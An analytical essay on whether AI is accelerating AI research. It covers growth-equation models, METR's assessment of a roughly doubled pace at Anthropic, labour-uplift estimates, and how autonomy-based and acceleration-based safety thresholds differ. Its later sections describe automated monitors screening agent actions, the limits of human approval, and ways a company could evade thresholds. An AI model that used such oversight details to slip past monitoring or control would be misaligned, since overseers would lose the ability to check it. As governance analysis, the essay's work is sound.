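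Those who expect a bottleneck can point to an estimate, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research compute in 2024 for final training runs and the other 90% for experiments and other runs that didn't go directly into a product. That split shows that experiments are valuable, but it doesn't show what researchers would do if labour were twenty times cheaper.

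Small experiments may also be a poor guide to large models. By one estimate in the same paper, better algorithms improve efficiency 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If the best ideas help only in large models, researchers need large amounts of computing power to find or use them.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) offers a way around the bottleneck. Better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. If the software level doubles and researchers keep testing models of the same capability, they can run twice as many tests. In the growth equation, this replaces C with C·A and makes self-sustaining acceleration much easier.

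There are two problems with this. Researchers may want to test their ideas on larger models as the best models improve, which would use up the savings. Experiments were also getting cheaper in the past, so estimates of β from past progress probably already include some of this benefit, and adding it again would count that part twice.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used changes in the relative prices of labour and experiment compute to try to estimate how easily labour can replace compute, but Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) argued for testing this experimentally. A laboratory could randomly assign its teams different amounts of labour and computing power and compare their results, though this would be expensive. It would be cheaper to ask research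 managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

The discussion so far holds experiment compute fixed, but companies keep adding more. Better models bring in more revenue and investment, which pay for more chips and more experiments. AI can also help design the chips. Forethought gives about 65% odds that improvements in chip technology alone would keep progress accelerating after full automation, higher than its odds for software. These loops are slower than the software loop because people have to build the factories and data centres, but like the software loop, they can run while people continue to approve experiments.

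### How long each round takes

In the growth equation, a better AI speeds up research immediately. In reality a company has to finish a model, test it and put it to work first. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, adds this delay. He describes the feedback with a number similar to the one epidemiologists use for how many people each infected person goes on to infect:

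R = χa/σ

Here a is how strongly better AI can raise research productivity, χ (chi) is the fraction of that benefit that survives the development process, and σ (sigma) is how quickly further progress gets harder. If R is above 1, a small extra improvement leads to larger ones in later rounds. If R is below 1, the effect of the extra improvement dies away. In terms of the growth equation, R is αφ/β.

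Burtsev states that χ does not measure autonomy. It can be high when people evaluate the AI's contributions efficiently, and low in a fully autonomous system whose results are mostly useless. The paper is theoretical, and nobody has measured R for a real laboratory.

The delay limits how fast the gains can build up. However fast the research goes, a small lead can grow by at most a factor of R in each round. If R is 1.5 and each round takes six months, the lead can grow by at most a factor of 2.25 a year. If human approval adds two weeks to each round, that maximum falls only to about 2.1. But if AI cut each round to two weeks, the same approval would double the length of the round.

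Human approval of each new model prevents the most extreme kind of growth, in which capability would reach infinity at a definite date. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) proves that this can't happen unless the time for each round shrinks towards zero, which it can't do if a person needs at least a day to approve each model. But this is limited protection, because growth could still be very fast. Suppose each round took a month, and the first improved the AI twofold, the second fourfold, the third eightfold, and so on. After six months the AI would be about two million times better by whatever measure was in use. A fixed minimum approval time doesn't rule out these numbers, though nobody is predicting them.

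A fast trend also wouldn't show on its own whether the feedback is sustaining itself. Burtsev shows that large amounts of money, staff and computing power can produce rapid progress even when R is below 1, and that R can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration. A similar question is already in dispute at Anthropic. *Iron Makes Iron* (2026) reports that some sceptics think spending on computing power explains the company's recent gains, because that spending is growing even faster than its models' capabilities.

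Self-amplifying growth can also happen across companies. Suppose two laboratories each have an R of 0.7 from their own work, so neither can sustain an acceleration alone. If each gets an extra 0.4 from the other's published research, shared tools and former staff, the combined R is 1.1, which is enough to sustain one. An inspector who looked only at each laboratory's own work would miss this, because both would be below the threshold.

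## Evidence from a laboratory where people direct the research

Anthropic's employees still direct the company's research, even though they work with some of the strongest AI models. If human direction were enough to keep AI progress slow, the company's models should be improving at about their old rate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, comes closest so far to testing this directly.

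### Eleven weeks with internal data

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They wanted to know whether the company's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether anything was likely to stop it.

thezvi reproduces METR's summary of the data it received. Anthropic supplied test scores for released and unreleased models, figures on training compute, and records of how efficient its algorithms had been over the years. It also supplied staff numbers, the amount of code that some research teams had merged, spending on AI agents, and internal surveys about how much AI helped each team. METR interviewed about 15 key employees, though the agreed scope left out the most sensitive topics.

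Lorica notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. For the unreleased models, it had to rely on Anthropic's own scores. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, but AI companies do give it free access to their models.

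Anthropic gave METR the data on the condition that Anthropic could redact anything not already public. METR could disclose only that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the report's findings depended on it. The full report was about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

### The measured doubling

Most of the evidence that remains public comes from one index, AECI, which is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast AECI rose before and after October 2025 and found that it has risen 1.9 times as fast since then (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that the past year brought as much benchmark progress as the two years from October 2023 to October 2025.

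The estimate depends a good deal on models that the public has never used. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic finished training three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October. Anthropic's documentation for Haiku 5.5, a released model, had given an acceleration of 1.7 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes the newer models.

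According to thezvi, someone looking only at the public models could still argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump and that progress otherwise continued at its old rate. A company can get a jump like that by training one much larger model, even if its research hasn't sped up. The unreleased models make this explanation less plausible because they continue the steeper trend, but nobody outside the company can test them.

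Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times that rate. This range is wider than the confidence interval, presumably because the interval covers only the statistical uncertainty about one index. The people who worked on the assessment also disagreed with each other.

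The result depends on how one analyses the test scores. Lorica reports that different choices give an acceleration of between 1.1 and 2.9 times, and that including models from other developers lowers it to 1.4 times. One possible reason for the lower figure is that Anthropic's earlier progress was slow, which METR lists as a possible source of overestimation. Suppose the company's index used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19, an acceleration of 1.9 times. If the normal rate across the industry had been 13.5 points, 19 would be only 1.4 times normal, and part of the acceleration would be Anthropic catching up.

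The tests also cover only tasks that a program or a language model can grade. In NewsBreak's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), METR cautions that the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks that are harder to define. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 finding that software maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written solutions that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark.

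A constant gap wouldn't create a false acceleration, though. If half of the passing solutions were useless in 2024 and half are useless now, the number of useful ones has still grown as fast as the score. The doubling would be an illusion only if the gap had widened since October 2025, which could have happened if Anthropic trained its models more heavily on tasks that resemble the tests.

METR might also be underestimating. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of the report's opening, includes METR's remark that AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' effects in the real world. Revenue is one rough measure of those effects. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold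 in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate so far in 2026. But the combined growth rate rose largely because Anthropic, whose revenue had been growing about tenfold a year for some time, became a bigger part of the total. Revenue therefore gives no clear sign of an acceleration at Anthropic itself, and it is weak evidence either way because it also depends on prices and demand.

Some acceleration seems likely. Several of the alternative analyses still show one, and METR's staff did not expect a large one, according to thezvi. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. It is much harder to tell from the public evidence whether the true figure is 1.4 or 2.

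### How much of it comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic uses more computing power every year, but it was already doing so before October 2025, so training compute could explain a steeper trend only if it had started growing faster. This weakens the sceptical view that spending on computing power explains the company's recent gains, at least for training compute. It is weaker evidence against a role for experiment compute, which could have grown faster even if training compute did not.

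In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez considers a hiring spree, a large new source of data and a research breakthrough as other explanations for the acceleration. Any of these could have started it, but METR did not think they could explain why it has lasted. A breakthrough in late 2025, for example, would lift the next model above the old trend, but later models would improve at the old rate from that higher starting point unless more breakthroughs followed at an unusual pace.

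METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered a lot in late 2025. If the overall pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. At the low end of METR's range, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.24 times the old rate.

The baseline may already include some help from AI. Shibu (2025), in *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*, describes an August 2025 study in which Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers. They reported that they got more done with AI and could fully hand over up to 20% of their work, mostly the tedious parts. If that help was raising the pace before October 2025, the pace multiplier, which compares today's rate with the rate before AI contributed much, is somewhat higher than METR's comparison implies.

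Readers have to take the 80% figure largely on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it. METR accepts that the public must rely on its judgement more than is ideal. It also says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote, in a response that ETV Bharat printed, that many of METR's conclusions match his own. He said AI is speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He defended the redactions, saying that the details are commercially sensitive and that publishing them would show other developers how to go faster, which would make the risks worse. He acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the speed of its progress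 within weeks.

His reason for the redactions is sensible if the speed-up is real, but it also suits a company that was about to sell shares to the public. Investors might welcome evidence of fast progress and worry about evidence of danger, so it isn't clear whether the company had more reason to overstate the speed-up or to understate it. A co-founder's agreement is therefore modest support for METR's conclusion, and the company's full data would be much stronger evidence.

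Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and much less through fully autonomous work. This is the finding that matters most for the objection. METR saw some signs that autonomous work will soon play a larger role, but most of the acceleration in the period it measured seems to have come from people using AI tools.

### Working back to labour uplift

If better tools doubled the overall pace, they must have made individual researchers much more than twice as productive. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much more. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment and has not seen the unredacted report.

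She begins by separating software from training compute. Suppose that in a normal year Anthropic doubles its training compute and improves its software enough to make each unit of that compute twice as useful. Its effective computing power then grows fourfold. Doubling the pace means making two normal years of progress in one, so effective computing power must grow sixteenfold. If training compute still only doubles, better software has to provide the remaining factor of eight. That is three doublings in a year instead of one, so software must improve three times as fast.

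If software previously supplied two thirds of the progress, it would need to improve only 2.5 times as fast. Cotra considers 2.5 to 3 reasonable, then widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

Software progress depends on experiments as well as researchers' working time. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally (α = 0.5 in the growth equation), so the rate of software progress rises with the square root of labour uplift. Doubling that rate requires a labour uplift of 4, and tripling it requires 9.

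Cotra's last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, while Anthropic's human workforce keeps growing at about its old rate, so AI has to help more and more to maintain the new pace. She suggests that today's uplift may need to be about 10, though she stresses that it could be substantially more or less.

An example shows where a number like that could come from. Suppose software used to triple each year and now improves 2.5 times as fast, which at first takes an uplift of 6.25. After six months, the software is about 2.3 times better than it would have been on the old trend. If β is 0.3, as in some earlier examples, maintaining that speed then takes an uplift about 1.6 times larger, or roughly 10. If β is 0.5, it takes an uplift of about 14.

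Cotra compares an uplift of 10 to giving a researcher ten working days for every day that passes in the outside world. She warns against picturing it as a tenfold increase in staff, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one. They have to coordinate, and some work can't be divided. She thinks Anthropic probably could not have sped up its research this much by hiring any number of people.

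The arithmetic is sound, but it magnifies any error in the starting figure. The table applies the first two steps to different estimates of the overall pace, assuming that software used to account for half of the progress and that AI caused all of the acceleration. It leaves out the adjustment for harder ideas.

| Overall pace compared with the baseline | Software progress | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|
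| 1.3 (low end of METR's range) | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 1.4 (with other developers' models) | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 2 (METR's best estimate) | 3 | 9 |
| 3 (high end of METR's range) | 5 | 25 |

A roughly twofold range in the overall pace corresponds to a tenfold range in labour uplift. METR's findings are therefore compatible with AI making researchers anywhere from somewhat under three to 25 times as productive.

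The square in the second step is another weak point. AI can speed up software progress by reducing the computing power that experiments need, as well as by saving people's time. If it also halved the computing power per experiment, the laboratory could run twice as many. An uplift of about 3, half of what Cotra's method gives, would then be enough to make software improve 2.5 times as fast.

METR's estimate is also evidence on whether experiments limit the pace of progress. If labour can hardly replace experiments, uplift can at most double the pace of software progress. With software supplying half of total progress, the overall pace could then be at most 1.5 times the old rate. METR's best estimate for AI's contribution alone is about 1.8 times. If that is right, either experiments limit progress less than this view implies, or something other than labour has helped, such as more efficient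 experiments. But the low end of METR's range is consistent with this view.

Cotra writes in the subtitle that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. An uplift of 10 doesn't establish that the acceleration will compound. With α = 0.5, that uplift raises research effort only about threefold, while the economists' rough threshold for self-sustaining acceleration was a tenfold rise over a smaller gain in capability. However, METR found no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, though it is not confident about this because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

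### What staff report

In October, Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model answered the same question in informal polls on Slack, a workplace chat program. On average, they estimated they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, The Indian Express reported. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. Cotra is surprised by how closely the figure of 12 matches her estimate of 10.

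The fit is not strong evidence, because METR considered the polls very weak evidence. According to Infobae, this was because people answered with little effort and because a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the company. An engineer who writes code 12 times as fast may then have to wait for a colleague's decision or for computing power. Cotra's method also allows anything from about 3 to 25, so a poll result almost anywhere in that range would have seemed to match.

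It is also unclear what poll respondents mean by "12 times as productive". Suppose a researcher asks an AI agent for twenty charts of an experiment's results. Making them by hand would have taken her two weeks, but without AI she would have made only the three she needed. If she counts all twenty, she will greatly overstate how much AI helped her research.

METR had raised similar doubts in May 2026, when it reviewed a survey of model use in Anthropic's February risk report. METR criticised the small sample, the coarse questions and the way the survey framed them. It also cited its own earlier research, which had found that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

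The best-known example of that research is a spring 2025 trial, which Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* describes in detail. METR recruited 16 experienced developers from major open-source projects. Each listed real tasks from their own work, split into pieces of an hour or two, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly decided for each of the 246 tasks whether the developer could use AI tools. The developers recorded their screens and reported how long the work took.

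The developers expected AI to make them faster, and afterwards they believed it had, by about 20%. In fact, the tasks took 19% longer when they could use it. There was no way to hide from the developers whether they were using AI, but random assignment means easier tasks can't explain the difference.

The trial is very weak evidence of how much AI helps Anthropic's researchers now. The developers in it used tools from early 2025 on large projects they already knew well, and models have improved greatly since. It is much better evidence that self-reports are unreliable, because experienced developers were wrong even about whether AI had helped with work they had just finished.

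METR researchers have since tried measures that depend less on what people believe. Amy Deng examined 5,305 transcripts of METR's technical staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to see whether such records could put an upper limit on the gains. In Kwa's calculation from Anthropic's merged code, every standard model he tried implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output by the second quarter of 2026, assuming a line of code was worth as much as before.

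That condition may not hold. A reader replying to Kwa described a team that can now test more product ideas, and more cheaply, but finds good ones about as often as before. At a company like that, merged code could rise steeply while useful results hardly changed. The extra tests are probably worth more in AI research, since a failed experiment can still rule out an idea. Even so, the eighth line of code is unlikely to be worth as much as the first.

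In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain, while Kwa's central estimate for about the same period was 2.5. If people exaggerated by the same proportion in October, their 12 would really be about 7.5. Developers in the 2025 trial overrated their speed by a factor of nearly one and a half, which would reduce 12 to about 8. Nobody knows whether such errors stay the same size as tools improve, so these are only rough guesses. Before any adjustment for harder ideas, an uplift of 7.5 would make software improve 2.7 times as fast and raise the overall pace to about 1.9, so the pace could roughly double even if the staff exaggerated their gains.

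### How far this supports the objection

The objection depends on AI tools speeding up progress while people remain in charge. This probably happened at Anthropic, where people directed the research, AI mostly assisted them, and the company's models improved faster. The argument used to rest on theoretical models and analogies. A measurement now supports it, although it comes from a single company and outsiders can't check most of it.

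But Anthropic was probably not running a loop in which people approved every experiment. In its April study of weak models supervising stronger ones, people apparently left individual experiments to the agents. The Indian Express wrote that human researchers "remain in control of the process", but that is the newspaper's description and could mean several things. People can choose the goals, read the results and decide what goes into the next model without approving each experiment. METR found that AI mostly assists people, though that doesn't show how many experiments people approved beforehand.

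So it matters whether the acceleration would have survived a strict approval rule. Suppose researchers at Anthropic have an uplift of 10, with human decisions making up 5% of the original work and AI doing the rest 19 times as fast. If a person must then approve every experiment, and approvals take up another 5% of the original work, the uplift falls to 6.8. With α = 0.5 and software supplying half of the progress, the overall pace falls from 2.1 times the old rate to 1.8 times. Approvals would have to take up 25% of the original work, rather than 5%, to bring the pace down to about 1.4 times the old rate.

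These inputs are guesses, but the pace falls much less than the uplift does because labour is only one driver of progress. A laboratory that approved every experiment with moderate care could probably have kept most of the acceleration METR measured, while one that reviewed every experiment slowly and thoroughly would have lost more than half of it.

Whether this pace is dangerous depends on how quickly everyone else can respond. If a health ministry needs two years to prepare, models would advance in that time as much as they used to in four. That is a serious loss of time for a ministry that was only just keeping up. But METR's data do not show that human-directed research can compress many years of progress into months.

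## What autonomy tests and acceleration tests say about the same laboratory

On 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met its own safety policy's threshold for dramatically faster AI progress. Its figures for August, however, showed no area of its AI research in which Claude worked fully autonomously. So Anthropic had met the threshold of an acceleration test but not that of an autonomy test, at least as people usually word these tests. The wording matters because some thresholds that look like autonomy tests measure something else.

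### How companies and experts word the thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The version that took effect on 8 July has a threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic treats it as crossed if either of two conditions holds. The replacement condition is that its models could fully substitute for all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The doubling condition is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress.

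The replacement condition is a very demanding autonomy test. Models that could do the work of all but ten of the researchers wouldn't meet it. Like the Beijing red line, it depends on what the models can do, so Anthropic couldn't avoid meeting it by having people approve the work.

The doubling condition is an acceleration test with an extra requirement about the cause. For the condition to be met, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. The rate must also be twice what the company would expect without that help. It must also be plausible that automation caused a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend would probably lead to even more acceleration if it continued. As in Cotra's calculation, a doubled rate means two normal years of progress in one year, not a doubling of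 researchers' productivity.

A pure acceleration test would ignore what caused the speedup. If a laboratory doubled its pace by hiring thousands of people and buying far more chips, a health ministry would have just as little time to prepare as if AI had done it. But the laboratory wouldn't meet Anthropic's condition, which requires AI to be the cause. That requirement makes more sense given that Anthropic wants to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement. Unlike extra staff, who don't make further hiring easier, a better model can help build the next one.

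In July Anthropic also decided that AI doesn't cross the threshold if it only keeps progress from slowing down. Suppose ideas have become so hard to find that progress would have halved without AI, but AI tools keep it at its old rate. AI has doubled the pace compared with a world without it, yet the models improve no faster than before. Anthropic wouldn't count this as crossing the threshold because the same balance might simply continue. That seems right for anyone worried about time to prepare, since the time available hasn't changed. But the pace could still rise quickly later if whatever was slowing progress went away. Anthropic, which had already clarified the definition in April, admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

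Anthropic used to rely more on autonomy. Its original 2023 policy automatically required stronger safeguards for any model that reached a threshold for replicating and adapting on its own. In October 2024 Anthropic reduced this threshold to a checkpoint that leads to further testing, because it had decided that the abilities it first described didn't justify those safeguards. The same revision added a threshold for AI that significantly advances AI development. In March 2025 Anthropic split that threshold into one level for fully automating entry-level research and another for dramatic acceleration.

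Other companies have combined the two ideas. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, warned of a system that "improves itself, which makes the system more capable of more improvements", according to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*. The cause in that scenario is an AI improving itself, but the harm is progress too fast for people to react to. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework described the risk as misuse of models "capable of accelerating the rate of AI progress", a phrase that fits an acceleration test and does not specify who does the research.

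*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) quotes that description. The paper came out of a two-day workshop where 20 experts tried to work out what counts as meaningful human approval, which the Beijing statement had not explained. They agreed on two thresholds, meant to aid discussion and not to trigger action.

The experts' automation threshold is the point where AI agents "automate most internal research and engineering". A company crosses it when giving up AI agents would reduce productivity more than laying off half its software engineers and researchers. The definition doesn't include approval or direction, although its wording makes it sound like an autonomy test.

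Comparing the loss of AI with the loss of half the staff measures labour uplift. If L people work with an uplift of u, they do as much research as uL people without AI. Laying off half of them leaves the equivalent of uL/2 people, while taking away the AI leaves L, so losing the AI is worse if u is above 2. The cut-off is lower if the company can choose whom to lay off. If losing the less productive half of the staff would reduce output by only 30%, losing the AI is worse once the uplift exceeds about 1.4.

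Kwa's central estimate of 2.5 for spring 2026 would already put Anthropic over this threshold, even though people were directing the research. But the threshold doesn't measure pace either, because a company could reach an uplift of 2.5 and still progress at its old rate if experiments were the bottleneck or ideas had become harder to find.

The workshop's other threshold, for rapid improvement, combines autonomy with speed. To cross it, AI agents must be able to reach catastrophic capabilities quickly, for example within a year. They must do so with less than 100 times the computing power leading developers use for training, and with help from no more than a handful of people with generic technical skills. Clymer and colleagues define catastrophic capabilities as those sufficient to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. They think AI may never cross this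 threshold.

A laboratory whose 500 researchers approved every experiment could reach the same capabilities in the same year without crossing the threshold, because 500 researchers are far more than a handful. A rule that requires both autonomy and speed misses every fast laboratory where people still do an important part of the work. Anthropic's policy avoids this gap because either condition is enough by itself.

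### What the autonomy tests find at Anthropic

Anthropic's own R&D Automation Index measures autonomy in the most detail. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* explains that the scale runs from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where AI does the work fully autonomously. Work that Claude "leads" is at AL4, and it rose from under 1% of Anthropic's AI R&D work in February 2026 to 26% in August. No measured area had reached AL5.

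Whether Anthropic passes depends on which level a regulator chooses. It passes easily if the limit is any work at AL5. If the limit is half of all work at AL4, it passed in August but might not pass for much longer. If the measure includes all work on which AI at least collaborates, the share was already above 90%. Business Today also reports that the industry has no standard method for measuring this, and that Anthropic acknowledges a risk in using AI systems to judge AI-generated work. Another company could therefore get a quite different result for the same kind of research.

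There is also some independent evidence that AI agents still do research poorly without people. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering and produced papers, but the researchers who had worked on the questions rejected both. Two papers are a very small sample, and people who already have their own answer to a question may be hard to impress. Still, the result fits Anthropic's own account. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote at the end of November that AI couldn't yet build its own successor but might be able to soon.

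A test based on human approval could give a different result. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. The company analysed more than a billion decisions by its research and engineering agents that month. An automated monitor, which checks every action before the agent carries it out, blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second automated system reviewed the agents' activity and sent about 50 high-priority cases a week to people.

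Approving each of those billion decisions, at one second per decision, would have taken about 1,600 people working full time for the whole month. Most of the decisions were presumably much smaller than an experiment, so the figures don't show how many experiments people approved. But Anthropic would clearly have violated a rule that required human approval for every action, even though none of its research areas counted as fully autonomous at the time. Two regulators who both said they were limiting autonomy could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the company.

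### What the acceleration test finds

Anthropic's assessment of the doubling condition changed within three months. In its August risk report, the company said AI made its research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, released in late September, it put the speed-up at a factor of 1.5 or more, according to thezvi. In early November, the company warned in its amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

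METR published its estimate of a roughly doubled pace that same week. A day later, Cotra compared METR's findings with both parts of the doubling condition, the pace and the cause, and concluded that Anthropic had probably already crossed the threshold. Anthropic reached the same conclusion in its next amendment. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as saying that it had met the threshold because of its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not because of what it had observed from current ones.

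Some of this change was probably real, since Anthropic finished training several stronger models during these months, but some was a matter of judgement. METR's plausible range for the pace is 1.3 to 3 times the old rate, which includes the threshold of 2, and nobody can measure the pace precisely enough to show that a company has just passed that threshold. The words "expect" and "plausible" in Anthropic's policy allow it to decide sooner, without such precision. They also leave much to the company's judgement, and a less cautious company could look at METR's figure of 1.9 and conclude that it was still below the threshold.

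Another difficulty is that the pace of progress isn't a property of any one model. In the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic says it does not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it is uncertain about this. Zinner points out that this is consistent with the company's announcement the next day that it had met the threshold. The first judgement is about a single model, while the second is about the direction of the whole company's research. An evaluator can test whether a model can complete a research task alone, but measuring acceleration means looking at several generations of models, including those the public hasn't seen.

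This difference could affect what the company has to do. Anthropic calls a model "highly capable" if it concludes that the model crosses the threshold for automated AI research. It promises a full external review when a risk report covers such a model and redactions prevent readers from judging the report's conclusions. But the November announcement was about future models and the overall pace, so a lenient reader could argue that the company had crossed the threshold while none of its existing models had, and that the promise didn't apply yet. A threshold on pace would work better if the resulting duties applied to the whole company.

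### Why poor independent researchers can be good assistants

In *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration*, the researcher Daniel Paleka explains why the two kinds of test can disagree so much. He objects to forecasting AI research by the length of the projects a model can complete on its own. That approach assumes AI will take on ever longer tasks until it can do whole research projects. He thinks the easier way to speed up research, for now, is for people and AI to work together, each doing what they are better at.

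Research requires taste and good ideas, and AI companies don't really know how to train for these. They could reward a model when its idea turns out well, but such results are few and often come long after the idea. Other parts of the job are much easier to train. A model can turn instructions into code, work out what a researcher meant, run an experiment and fix small faults, look for bugs, or flag strange data. These tasks take up a large part of researchers' time, and it is usually clear whether the model has done them well. Companies can also record their researchers at work and train models to imitate them.

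Suppose a researcher spends ten days on a project, one choosing the idea and judging the results, and nine writing code, running experiments and fixing problems. An AI that does the nine days' work almost instantly but has no useful ideas would score zero on a test of complete research projects. The researcher could still use it to finish ten projects in the time she used to need for one. Another AI might complete one project in twenty alone and be no help with the other nineteen. It would score 5%, more than the first AI, but save only about 5% of the work.

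The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were closer to the first kind. They could do the engineering but didn't produce papers that experts accepted. Such agents do poorly as independent researchers but could still be very useful assistants.

Paleka's title slightly overstates the argument, which applies only to low scores. Low scores on autonomous research are weak evidence about whether AI is speeding up a laboratory, but high scores would be strong evidence that it is, since an AI that could complete good research projects cheaply and reliably by itself would almost certainly speed research up.

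Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had the same problem. The company argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR reviewed the argument in May and found that the evidence didn't adequately support it, partly because the argument overlooked how much AI could speed up AI research before fully automating it.

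METR agreed with the conclusion anyway, because its own evaluations indicated that Opus 4.6 couldn't do research in key fields and no public reports had appeared of the model automating one. These are good reasons to accept a claim about full automation, but they are evidence about autonomy, so Paleka's argument applies to them too. METR later found that Anthropic's models had been improving faster since October 2025, before both the February report and the May review. Other causes may have mattered more than AI at first, but a reader who relied on the evidence about automation would not have known that the pace had changed.

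By August Anthropic was addressing acceleration directly, stating that research was not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. Rodriguez reports that the company invited METR to examine the claim that its models had not reached the threshold. The question had shifted from whether AI could replace the researchers to how much it was speeding them up, and the answer to this new question had changed within three months.

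### Four combinations of autonomy and pace

Laboratories can differ in how autonomous their AI is and how fast they make progress. The table shows how a laboratory with each combination would do on two tests. The threshold is fully autonomous research for the autonomy test and double the old pace of progress for the acceleration test.

| How autonomous the AI is | Pace of progress | Example | Autonomy test | Acceleration test |
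|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Slow | Anthropic before October 2025 | Passes | Passes |
| Low | Fast | Anthropic in autumn 2026 | Passes | Fails |
| High | Slow | An unattended agent that modestly improves a language model | Fails | Passes |
| High | Fast | A fully automated leading laboratory (hypothetical) | Fails | Fails |

Anthropic's situation in autumn 2026 is what one would expect if the objection to autonomy tests is right. If the danger is that governments and safety researchers have too little time to prepare, Anthropic passed the autonomy test when it should have failed.

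A-Evolve-Training is close to the opposite case, because it runs unattended but makes modest gains. A regulator who shut it down as dangerously fast self-improvement would be acting on a false alarm. But someone who worries about losing control of AI might still want to know about it, because an unattended system can behave in ways nobody intended even when it makes slow progress. The method would also deserve more attention in a laboratory that gave it the computing power to train a leading model.

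Either test should identify a laboratory where autonomy and pace are both high. No laboratory is known to be in this position, but some are aiming for it. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028. An autonomy test could therefore warn well of the most extreme case but miss rapid progress in the years before it, while humans are still in the loop.

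A laboratory can pass both tests and still be unsafe, because neither test measures how dangerous its models are. Slow progress directed entirely by people can produce a model that helps with building a biological weapon, if the previous model was already close to that ability.

Acceleration tests can also give wrong results. Suppose a company two years behind its rivals copies their published methods and catches up in one year. Its pace has doubled, but the world hasn't gained any new capabilities, because its rivals' models already had them. A test that measured only acceleration would raise a false alarm, at least about the time left to prepare. Anthropic's requirement that AI plausibly caused the doubling would prevent this false alarm, but a company could also use such a requirement to evade the test by attributing its acceleration to hiring or new data.

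An acceleration test can also give a false pass. In Burtsev's model, a laboratory's feedback can become strong enough to sustain itself before anyone notices a change in pace, and a test that waits for an observed doubling would miss that moment. Anthropic's "observe or expect" wording can cover this case, but only if somebody has a good reason to expect the acceleration before it appears in the measurements.

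### Autonomy as an early sign

Defenders of autonomy tests can argue that rising autonomy is one such reason. The share of research that Claude leads rose from under 1% to 26% during a year in which Anthropic's pace roughly doubled. METR also saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role. Perhaps AI first speeds people up and then takes over more of the work, in which case growing autonomy would be a sign of further acceleration.

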